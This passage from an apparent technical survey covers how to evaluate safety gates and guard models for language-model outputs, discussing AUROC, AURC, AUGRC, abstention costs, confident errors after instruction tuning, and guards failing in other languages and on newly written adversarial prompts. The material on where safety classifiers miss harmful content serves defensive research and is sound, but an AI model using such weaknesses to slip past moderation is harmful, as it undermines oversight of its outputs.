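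The six counts in the example do not determine AUROC or AUPRC, because they don't show how outputs rank within each row. If the risky outputs in each row score higher than all the safe ones there, AUROC is 0.99 and AUPRC is 0.62. If they score lower than all the safe ones, AUROC falls to 0.88 and AUPRC to 0.02, even though the gate makes the same decisions.

AUROC does not depend on how common risky outputs are, so it does not show how many false alarms a rare risk brings. In the example, 94% of the blocks are wrong even with an AUROC of 0.99. AUPRC does depend on how common risky outputs are, which makes it hard to compare across test sets. A constant score has an AUPRC equal to the share of risky cases, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* That share is 0.001 in the example but 0.5 on a benchmark with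 equal numbers of risky and safe texts. An AUPRC of 0.4 would therefore be excellent in the example but worse than a constant score on the benchmark.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate describes a real gate better, because it measures performance at one threshold. In the example, 1% of safe outputs score above the band's upper limit, where recall is 60%, and 5% score above the lower limit, where recall is 90%. Evaluating a band requires both pairs of figures. Chegini and colleagues used recall at a 1% false positive rate to show how much recall a guard can lose when it reasons first. The measure doesn't show the absolute number of false alarms, which is 999 here. It can also depend on very few examples, since in a test set with 500 safe texts, the five that score highest determine the 1% threshold.

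### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the gate decides, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. To draw it, one sorts a guard's verdicts from most to least confident, accepts the first, then the first two, and so on, and computes the error rate each time. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of these error rates:

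$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of $N$ verdicts. A lower AURC is better. If the verdicts are ranked at random, the expected error rate is the same at every coverage, so the expected AURC equals the guard's overall error rate.

The curve shows how many errors remain when the gate decides only a given share of cases. But it covers only bands centred on 0.5, such as the band from 0.2 to 0.8 produced by a minimum confidence of 0.8. It therefore doesn't include the band from 0.02 to 0.80 that followed from the costs in the previous section.

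Selective risk also counts a needless refusal and a dangerous reply as the same kind of error. The gate in the example decides 95,970 outputs and gets 1,009 wrong, so its coverage is 96.0% and its selective risk is 1.05%. Passing all 100,000 outputs unchecked would score better on both measures, with 100% coverage and 0.1% selective risk.

Even when all errors are equally bad, the area can mislead an operator who has already chosen a coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that did best at coverages from 50% to 70% but was inferior at 80%. Such a method can have a favourable area and still be the wrong choice for an operator who needs 80% coverage.

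### Why AURC overweights the most confident errors

An error in the most confident verdict raises $R_k$ at every coverage, and at low coverage it raises it enormously. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the exact weights. An error in position $j$ from the top has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

With 10,000 verdicts, an error at the very top of the ranking has a weight of 9.8, and an error in the middle has a weight of 0.69. The first counts 14 times as much, although a gate with 96% coverage lets both through and the two may do equal harm.

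*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. Three invented rankings of ten verdicts reproduce the effect. AUROC here compares the confidence of right and wrong verdicts.

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
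| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but B's AURC is half of A's. C has lower accuracy and AUROC than A but a better AURC.

The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ cases instead of by the accepted ones. AUGRC is therefore the share of all cases that end as undetected errors, averaged over every coverage. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors,

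$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. It always improves if accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them. In one comparison, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC because a few of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The photos behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Safety labels are at least as open to dispute, so AURC may penalise a guard heavily for an annotator's mistake.

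AUGRC has limits too. When two scores rank the same set of verdicts, accuracy is equal, so AUGRC orders the scores as AUROC would. It also averages over coverages that no operator would choose. Traub and colleagues suggest computing only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant, and they use ordinary selective risk to describe a system whose threshold is already fixed.

### Comparing gates at the same coverage

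Any single score for an abstaining system implicitly sets how much an abstention counts against it. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Measured over all questions, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Overall accuracy counts an abstention as wrong, while the rate of wrong answers counts it as right. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

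Their solution is to move the threshold of one system until its coverage matches the other's, then compare selective risk. At equal coverage, a system can have lower risk only if it gives better answers or is better at choosing which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues measured these two effects separately for TruthRL, a method that trains a model to decide for itself when to abstain. They compared it with thresholds on the original model's answers and averaged the results over three models and three sets of factual questions.

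| Method | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Threshold on log-probability | 59.5% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. An external gate using this stronger score was as good as the trained model at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points. The first row matters most for a token-probability gate. It shows that about four in ten of the answers the gate withheld were right.

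### How far a gate is from the ideal

A perfect score would place every right verdict above every wrong one. If the guard is right in a share $a$ of all cases, the accuracy among the share $c$ that the gate decides can be at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ceiling as a first check, before any work on the score. If a model is right in 4.6% of all cases and answers only a tenth of them, its accuracy on that tenth cannot exceed 46%, even if the tenth includes every case it gets right.

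For most guards the ceiling is much higher. Na's ResponseGuard was right in 82.8% of cases, so an ideal gate could decide half of them without any errors, 5.5 percentage points better than the real one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that such gaps, added up over all coverages, equal a known measure named excess AURC. They also trace the gap to five sources:

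| Source | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | The input does not determine the right label | Repeated labelling |
| A limited model | The model cannot represent the pattern | A larger or better-taught model |
| Ranking | Confident errors sit above doubtful right verdicts | A score with new information |
| Small samples | Thresholds and error rates vary by chance | More validation data |
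| Training flaws and changed inputs | Live cases differ from the test cases | Adapting the model to the new inputs |

The five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap rather than its exact size, but they still help an operator decide what to fix. Temperature scaling, for instance, does not help a two-label guard whose problem is ranking. If experts disagree about whether a reply is unsafe, even a much better score cannot close the whole gap.

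### What recent tests found

The most direct evidence on guards comes from *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study in which Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained second models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct. Some of these models read the text and the verdict and answered with a token for "correct" or "incorrect", whose probability served as the score. The researchers tested them on three guards and 13 datasets, each time holding one dataset out of training.

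Without ranking, the three guards had AURCs between 0.330 and 0.438, equal to their error rates. The best second model for each guard reduced this to between 0.170 and 0.217. With a 10% error rate allowed among the verdicts the gate keeps, the best rankings kept 23.8% to 36.1% of verdicts. At 15%, they kept 37.5% to 52.0%. So even with the best rankings, at least 48% of verdicts would have gone to a fallback. The test sets consist largely of attacks, and ordinary traffic should be easier. But the researchers found these operating points using the test labels, which an operator would not have in advance.

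AURC can reveal little about performance at a particular operating point. In one case, a second model received only a noisy string of bits derived from the text, to protect users' privacy. It lowered AURC by 18% to 35%, but at a 10% error rate it kept only 14.4% of one guard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards' verdicts. Its ranking helped mostly at coverages where the error rate was still too high.

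Faulkner and colleagues pooled the results from all 13 datasets to draw each curve, although a separately trained version of the second model had scored each dataset. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns about this kind of pooling because a confidence of 0.8 from one version may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. A pooled AURC can therefore differ considerably from the average of the separate AURCs. Faulkner and colleagues' scores were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 20.6% at best, so they advise choosing limits from measured error rates instead of reading the scores as probabilities.

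Agnimo and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of scores based on an answer's own tokens. They tested 46 uncertainty measures on every pairing of four datasets and three older open models, and concluded that "no estimator is uniformly reliable". The measures ranked very differently from one dataset to another, with Kendall's τ between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Rankings were more similar between models on the same dataset, with τ from 0.30 to 0.71.

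In one panel, Llama-2-13B summarised documents or answered questions about them, and people marked unsupported statements. Answer length predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty measure. Of the shortest fifth of answers, 27% had at least one error, against 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, length barely predicted errors. An operator who sees an AUROC of 0.7 for a new score should therefore check whether counting tokens does as well. The probability of the whole answer, which takes almost no computation, remained a strong baseline on average, though its rank varied from panel to panel.

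### Too few errors to measure

A large test set can still contain too few errors to measure a gate well. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) compared five confidence signals on 60 answers to school mathematics problems, of which only 4 were wrong. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had the highest AUROC, 0.821, but its 95% interval ran from 0.475 to 1.000, so the signal could have been anything from perfect to no better than chance. The other four signals had AUROCs between 0.625 and 0.750, and their intervals also reached 0.5 or lower.

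In another of Sethi's tests, counting tied scores properly raised an AUROC from 0.870 to 0.919. The 30 most confident of 50 answers seemed to be 100% correct, but the cut-off split a group of eight answers with the same score, and other ways of breaking the tie gave accuracies as low as 96.7%. A guard with saturated scores produces huge groups of ties, so its published AUROC may depend heavily on how the software handles them. Sethi recommends reporting the number of errors in the test and how often the gate acted. In one experiment, three gates changed none of the 60 answers, so their results could not show whether the gates worked.

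In the 100,000-output example, the 10 risky outputs that the gate passed are the hardest to count. People could label all 5,089 outputs that it blocked or abstained on, but labeling all 94,911 that it passed would be impractical. A random sample of 1,000 passed outputs would contain no risky ones nine times out of ten. Finding none would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 280 risky outputs among all those passed. If risky outputs in the abstention band count as caught, recall could then be anywhere from 24% to 100%.

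### Errors with different costs

Expected calibration error (ECE) has a weakness related to AURC's: it doesn't account for how the scores will be used. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useful score can have a high ECE and a useless one can have an ECE of zero. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a scorer gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, yet the ECE is 25%. If a riskier task requires 90% confidence, no answer scores high enough to be trusted, but the ECE is still 25%.

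They propose a measure named EURO, which depends on the confidence $u$ that a task requires:

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,T + u\,W}{(1-u)\,T_{\text{all}} + u\,W_{\text{all}}}$$

$T$ is the number of right answers that the scorer accepts, and $W$ is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. $T_{\text{all}}$ and $W_{\text{all}}$ are the total numbers of right and wrong answers. The scorer above gets 1.0 at $u = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $u = 0.9$. But at the stricter setting, a scorer that rejects everything also gets 0.9, so a high EURO does not guarantee a useful gate.

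EURO still gives every wrong answer the same cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, estimate a separate cost for each of 15,000 questions by having language models compare them in groups of four and pick the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and a needless refusal loses 2. Answering is then worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least

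$$\frac{L-2}{L+1}$$

For $L = 5$ this is 50%, and for $L = 50$ it is 94%. In their comparison of 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7%. Gemini still had the higher utility score, 0.823 against 0.730, partly because half of the questions called for a refusal and Gemini refused more of those. The models' interfaces gave no usable confidence scores, so the comparison tested only whether each model answered or refused, not how well it ranked its answers.

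When the costs are known, the simplest measure of a gate is its total cost. The previous section set the costs at 100 for passing a risky output, 10 for blocking a safe one and 2 for abstaining. The example gate's total is 19,050, made up of 1,000 for the risky outputs it passes, 9,990 for the safe ones it blocks and 8,060 for its abstentions. Without a gate, the total would be only 10,000, for the 100 risky outputs.

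The last column of the three-by-two table shows why. Only 5.7% of the outputs the gate blocks are risky, far below the 80% at which blocking becomes better than abstaining. In the band, 0.74% of outputs are risky, below the 2% at which abstaining becomes better than passing. If the gate instead abstained on the 1,059 outputs it now blocks and passed all the others, the total would fall to 6,118.

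## Confident errors on rare and hard inputs

Abstention bands rely on a gate's errors falling inside the band more often than its correct decisions do, which may not hold for unusual inputs. Given an obscure name, a model may spread its probability over several answers, and the gate abstains. But the model may also assign a probability of 0.97 to a wrong name, and the gate then passes that answer.

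### Four meanings of "rare"

The word "rare" covers four situations, which cause different problems for a gate.

| What is rare | Example | Problem for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the training data | A birthday that appears in a single obituary | The model may guess |
| A kind of input in the calibration sample | Welsh messages in a sample that is nearly all English | The operator does not know the error rate for Welsh |
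| Harm in the traffic | One unsafe output in 1,000 | Most blocks may be wrong, even with a good guard |
| An output of the model | A reply that one input in a million triggers | Tests on random inputs do not find it |

Each can occur without the others. A guard may judge Welsh messages well even if the operator's sample contains none. An openly worded request for bomb-making instructions may be one message in 100,000 and still be easy to recognise.

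A hard input is one that the model often gets wrong, whether or not anything about it is rare. The question "What is 70,412 plus 1?" has probably appeared in very few training texts, yet a current model answers it easily because addition follows a simple pattern. Counting the letters in a word is an ordinary task that needs no obscure knowledge, but it can be hard. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although there is only one. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly, so an input that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

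### Why errors collect on facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect errors on facts that are scarce in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that another statement from the same source would concern someone missing from the training set at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

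The model cannot work out those missing birthdays, because no pattern connects a name with a date. It could avoid mistakes by always writing "I don't know". But a base model, which has only learned to continue text, imitates its training text, and people who write about a birthday usually state it. A base model that imitates them closely will therefore state dates it does not know, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

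The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the set, and $m$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures a limited kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text produce statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. With $s$ at 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18% minus $\delta$. With the same $s$ but only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate.

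The proof assumes that every right answer is random and unrelated to the others, that the training text has no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask about the same mix of subjects as the training text. Errors in the training text would lead the model to make more errors. Patterns in the facts would lead it to make fewer, since a person's name often hints at a nationality or a decade of birth. The theorem also applies only to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid these errors entirely by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

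To explain why the errors would be confident, one has to look at the training that follows, because a calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. A gate would easily catch such an answer.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models at that stage. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. This argument explains why developers have a reason to train models that guess, but not how that training affects the token probabilities of the guesses.

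### What tuning does to errors above 0.95

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They scored each answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the answer as confident if the score was at least 0.95.

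The error rates below follow from the paper's counts of confident answers.

| Model | Base: right / wrong | Error rate | Tuned: right / wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,378 / 97 | 3.9% | 4,133 / 1,366 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,885 / 50 | 2.6% | 5,140 / 1,768 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,406 / 38 | 2.6% | 4,996 / 596 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,690 / 56 | 3.2% | 4,766 / 560 | 10.5% |
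| Qwen3-14B | 2,727 / 104 | 3.7% | 6,727 / 2,061 | 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because tuned models score more answers above 0.95, both right and wrong. The error rate among confident answers matters more for a gate, and it rose by a factor of 3 to 10. If a gate passed every Mistral-7B answer at 0.95 or above, about one in 25 of the passed answers would be wrong with the base model and one in four with the tuned model.

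Wrong answers still tended to score lower than right ones here, as the band assumes. Of the tuned Mistral model's wrong answers, 89% scored below 0.95, compared with 55% of its right ones, so the gate would hold back a larger share of errors than of correct answers. But 58% of all the model's answers were wrong, so the 11% of errors that scored 0.95 or higher still make up a quarter of what the gate passes. An operator therefore also needs to know how often the model is wrong on this kind of question.

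Raising the limit does not help much. When Huang and colleagues dropped the least confident 30% of the tuned Mistral model's confident answers, the error rate among the rest fell only from 25.4% to 20.9%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 26.2% to 18.0%.

The errors appear to be genuine. Software marked the answers by searching the text for accepted names, which can cause a correct answer with an unusual spelling to be marked wrong. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements, such as that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*.

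### Obscure subjects and repeated mistakes

PopQA records the monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject. Confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly views. The base models mostly gave low probabilities to their answers about these subjects, whereas the tuned models often gave a made-up answer a probability close to 1.

When a model was confidently wrong about an obscure subject, the right answer often ranked far below its top choice. Huang and colleagues checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have written. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the median rank was 6 on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known things, but 42 on PopQA. A fallback that asks the same model to choose again is therefore unlikely to help much on an obscure subject, and looking the answer up would work better.

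Sampling more answers also exposes few of these errors. The researchers drew ten further answers to each question, with enough randomness to vary the wording. In 68.4% of cases, Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong name. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for tuned ones.

That last figure probably describes only confident answers. Gabriel and Wang used the same two datasets and got an AUROC of 0.79 for agreement among samples, but they included answers at every level of confidence. Huang and colleagues included only answers with confidence above 0.95 and got 0.52 to 0.54. Sampling can therefore work well on average and still fail to catch the errors that a token-probability gate misses.

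### How firm the figures are

The counts in *The Alignment Paradox* are inconsistent. A second set of figures lists 63 confident errors for Mistral-7B before tuning and 1,630 after. With the correct answers listed beside them, these counts give error rates among confident answers of 1% and 15%, instead of 4% and 25%. For Qwen3-8B, the number of confident errors rises 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another. The tables are also inconsistent on whether tuning raised or lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy. Every version shows a large increase in confident errors, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

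To test whether the chat format caused the increase in confident errors over the base models, the researchers gave tuned models the bare question without the usual chat markers. The tuned Mistral-7B then made 864 confident errors, compared with 1,630 with the chat format and 63 for the base model. The researchers conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the effect, but by their own counts, removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. An operator who changes the prompt template should therefore measure the gate's errors again.

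The clearest evidence about training comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Its answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length cannot explain the result.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
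| After training on sample answers | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

After tuning, the share of correct answers above 0.95 nearly quadrupled and the share of wrong answers above 0.95 rose almost 14-fold, so a gate would pass many more of both.

### Remedies after and during training

Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that leave the model's weights unchanged, and required each to keep at least 97% of the right answers. The best, DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier layer, removed 8.3% of the confident errors. A majority vote over several sampled answers removed 6.8%. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% but lost about a third of the right answers. In one case, asking for a second look left a model with only 1.9% of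 its right answers.

Changing the training had more effect. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the model learns from pairs of answers of which people prefer one. The loss for a pair is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, however large $\Delta$ already is. If the model does not know which answer is true, it can still lower the loss by making one of them ever more probable.

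The remedy replaces $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap:

$$M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\log V}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions before this training, and $V$ is the size of its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 if the model was certain beforehand and 1.4 if it gave every token the same probability. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the cap, the pair stops pushing the probabilities further apart.

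In a test on Mistral-7B, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes over the training data, and the standard version made 2,409, which gives the paper's headline reduction of 35.3%. After one pass, the capped version made 1,591 and the standard version made 1,630, a reduction of 2.4%. The cap therefore mostly prevented the extra confident errors that come from training for too long, and left most of the original ones in place.

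### Evidence from larger models

The five pairs in *The Alignment Paradox* have 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and there is little direct evidence on larger ones. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Huang and colleagues' results point in the same direction, but results on multiple-choice questions don't measure how often the model would write a wrong name with a probability above 0.95.

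Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Sampling several answers would expose this error, unlike most of the confident errors in the smaller models.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the count on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3.X models, because those models' interfaces do not return log-probabilities, but they could repeat it on large open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3. Until someone does, an operator should treat the error rates above 0.95 as specific to the models tested and measure the rate for the model in use.

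### Hard problems and early commitment

On a reasoning problem, a model may write hundreds of tokens before it gives its answer. If it chooses a wrong method early on, it may still carry out every later step fluently. Suppose the first 400 tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.85 and the next 1,600 have a mean of 0.99. The geometric mean of the whole text is then 0.96. A gate with a limit of 0.95 would pass the answer, although the first 400 tokens alone would have failed.

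Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for this pattern in mathematics, science and coding problems. For each solution, they computed ten features from the token probabilities, including the average and maximum entropy. They calculated each one over the first 128 tokens, several longer openings up to 2,048 tokens, and the whole text. They then trained a separate logistic regression on the features from each length to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

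The researchers call a pattern committed failure when some opening portion of the text predicts errors better than the whole text, and they call the best cut-off the commitment point. When the whole text predicts best, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty. Of 23 combinations of model and problem set, 14 showed committed failure and 9 showed persistent uncertainty. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

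This count is weaker evidence than it seems. A combination counts as committed only if an opening beats the whole text, so all 14 were bound to fit the prediction. One of several openings may also beat the whole text by chance. Across the pooled results, the best opening's average advantage was only 0.013 in AUPRC, and the interval included zero in most of the committed cases. The advantage was clearer for Gemma 4 31B on coding problems and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics. GPT-4o showed persistent uncertainty on mathematics, and the opening's advantage was only 0.005 on science questions.

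In theory, a check that samples several solutions should also miss committed failures, because the model would keep making the same mistake. The researchers tested this on graduate-level science questions with three models, including one whose failures they had classed as committed. Agreement among 15 solutions predicted errors with an AUPRC of about 0.78, versus about 0.42 for the token probabilities of a single solution. Agreement was therefore still useful even in the committed case. A gate's developer could still test whether a score from the opening works better than an average over the whole text, since both come from the same log-probabilities.

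In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers changed when they reworded the question, used five differently tuned copies of the model, or sampled repeatedly. The AUROCs for predicting errors from these measures ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 on TriviaQA, a recall task, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a reasoning task made up of grade-school mathematics problems. An AUROC of 0.33 means that wrong answers usually looked more certain than right ones.

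The GSM8K results are flawed, though, because the researchers counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference solution, which is a poor way to mark arithmetic. The expected calibration errors on GSM8K, from 81% to 93%, also suggest a problem with the labels or with how the researchers grouped answers. Tomani and colleagues had earlier found that uncertainty measures barely beat chance on such problems, which supports the general conclusion, but they tested older models.

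Even on TriviaQA, 17% of answers were wrong on the questions where a model's answers varied least under both rewording and sampling. For example, when asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B consistently named "The Gangster", while the expected answer was *The Kentuckian*.

### Guard models in other languages

A guard model can also be confidently wrong because the text looks unlike anything it learned to label. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested this in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. One of the guards they tested, PolyGuard, gives a probability of harm. The table shows how well it ranked the two kinds of statement, and its errors at a threshold of 0.5.

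| Language | AUROC | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 40.0% | 56.7% |

With an AUROC close to 0.5, every interval of scores contains nearly the same mix of hateful and harmless statements, so no choice of limits for the abstention band can help much. Individual native speakers could judge the statements, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

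PolyGuard missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, but it also flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi. A developer who published only the false-alarm rate would give the wrong impression that the guard serves Hindi speakers best.

A guard can perform poorly in a language even after being trained on it. PolyGuard's seventeen training languages included both Arabic and Hindi. A larger model did not solve the problem either. Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUROC in the nine other languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

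A guard's measured error rates would differ somewhat between languages by chance even if its true error rate were the same in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 examples in each and a true error rate of 10%, the expected gap between the best and worst languages is 9.2 percentage points. PolyGuard's gap in missed hate was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

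The test is limited because it uses posts that contain hate speech, while the guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot. Also, none of the eleven languages is truly short of training text. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing the weaknesses of guards that rely on wording.

Training a guard on the languages it will handle can close most of the gap with English. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages. On prompts, its F1 score was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other languages, and the difference was even smaller on responses. These scores were measured at one threshold, so they don't show whether the guard's risk scores are equally well calibrated in every language.

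Models can also be less confident in an unfamiliar language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined how often 61 chatbot configurations gave in to harmful requests in ten languages. Responses in languages with little training text had higher entropy, which would help a gate that reads the answer's own tokens. Of the configurations, 22 were easier to mislead in English than in those languages. The study covers the chatbots' own refusals, and a guard model may not behave the same way.

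### New topics and newly written prompts

Results by type of harm show why rare inputs should be distinguished from hard ones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports F1 scores for seven categories of harm. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.78 in its best category and 0.38 in its worst. Every model in the comparison scored only about 0.40 on sensitive information. Nothing suggests that such requests are especially rare. They may be hard because the same request for an address can be harmless or harmful depending on who is asking.

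Another kind of error occurs when an unsafe prompt fits none of the categories on the guard's list. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether models could recognise when this was the case. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force such prompts into one of the listed categories. This may be harmless if the gate only separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, but it matters if each category has its own limits.

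A guard can still perform fairly well when its training and test data come from different sources. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the largest version of a small guard had an F1 of 87.5% on a test set when trained on data from the same source, and 82.1% when trained on data from a different one.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger drop in accuracy on newly written prompts. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it was right on just 56.2% of the public prompts. A guard may do well on public prompts because it saw them, or similar ones, in training.

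These drops partly reflect the mix of prompts. The public set contains several hundred harmless prompts, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B seems to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts overall, so it was hardly worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts overall, so it did do worse on the new ones. The small number of new prompts gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote them for this study, possibly favouring attacks that seemed likely to succeed. The study recorded only the guards' verdicts, so it does not show how many of the new errors an abstention band would have caught.

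### Outputs too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so rare that a random test will probably miss them. If one input in a million triggers a harmful reply, a test with 65,536 random inputs has a 94% chance of finding none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate such probabilities even when random sampling finds no examples.

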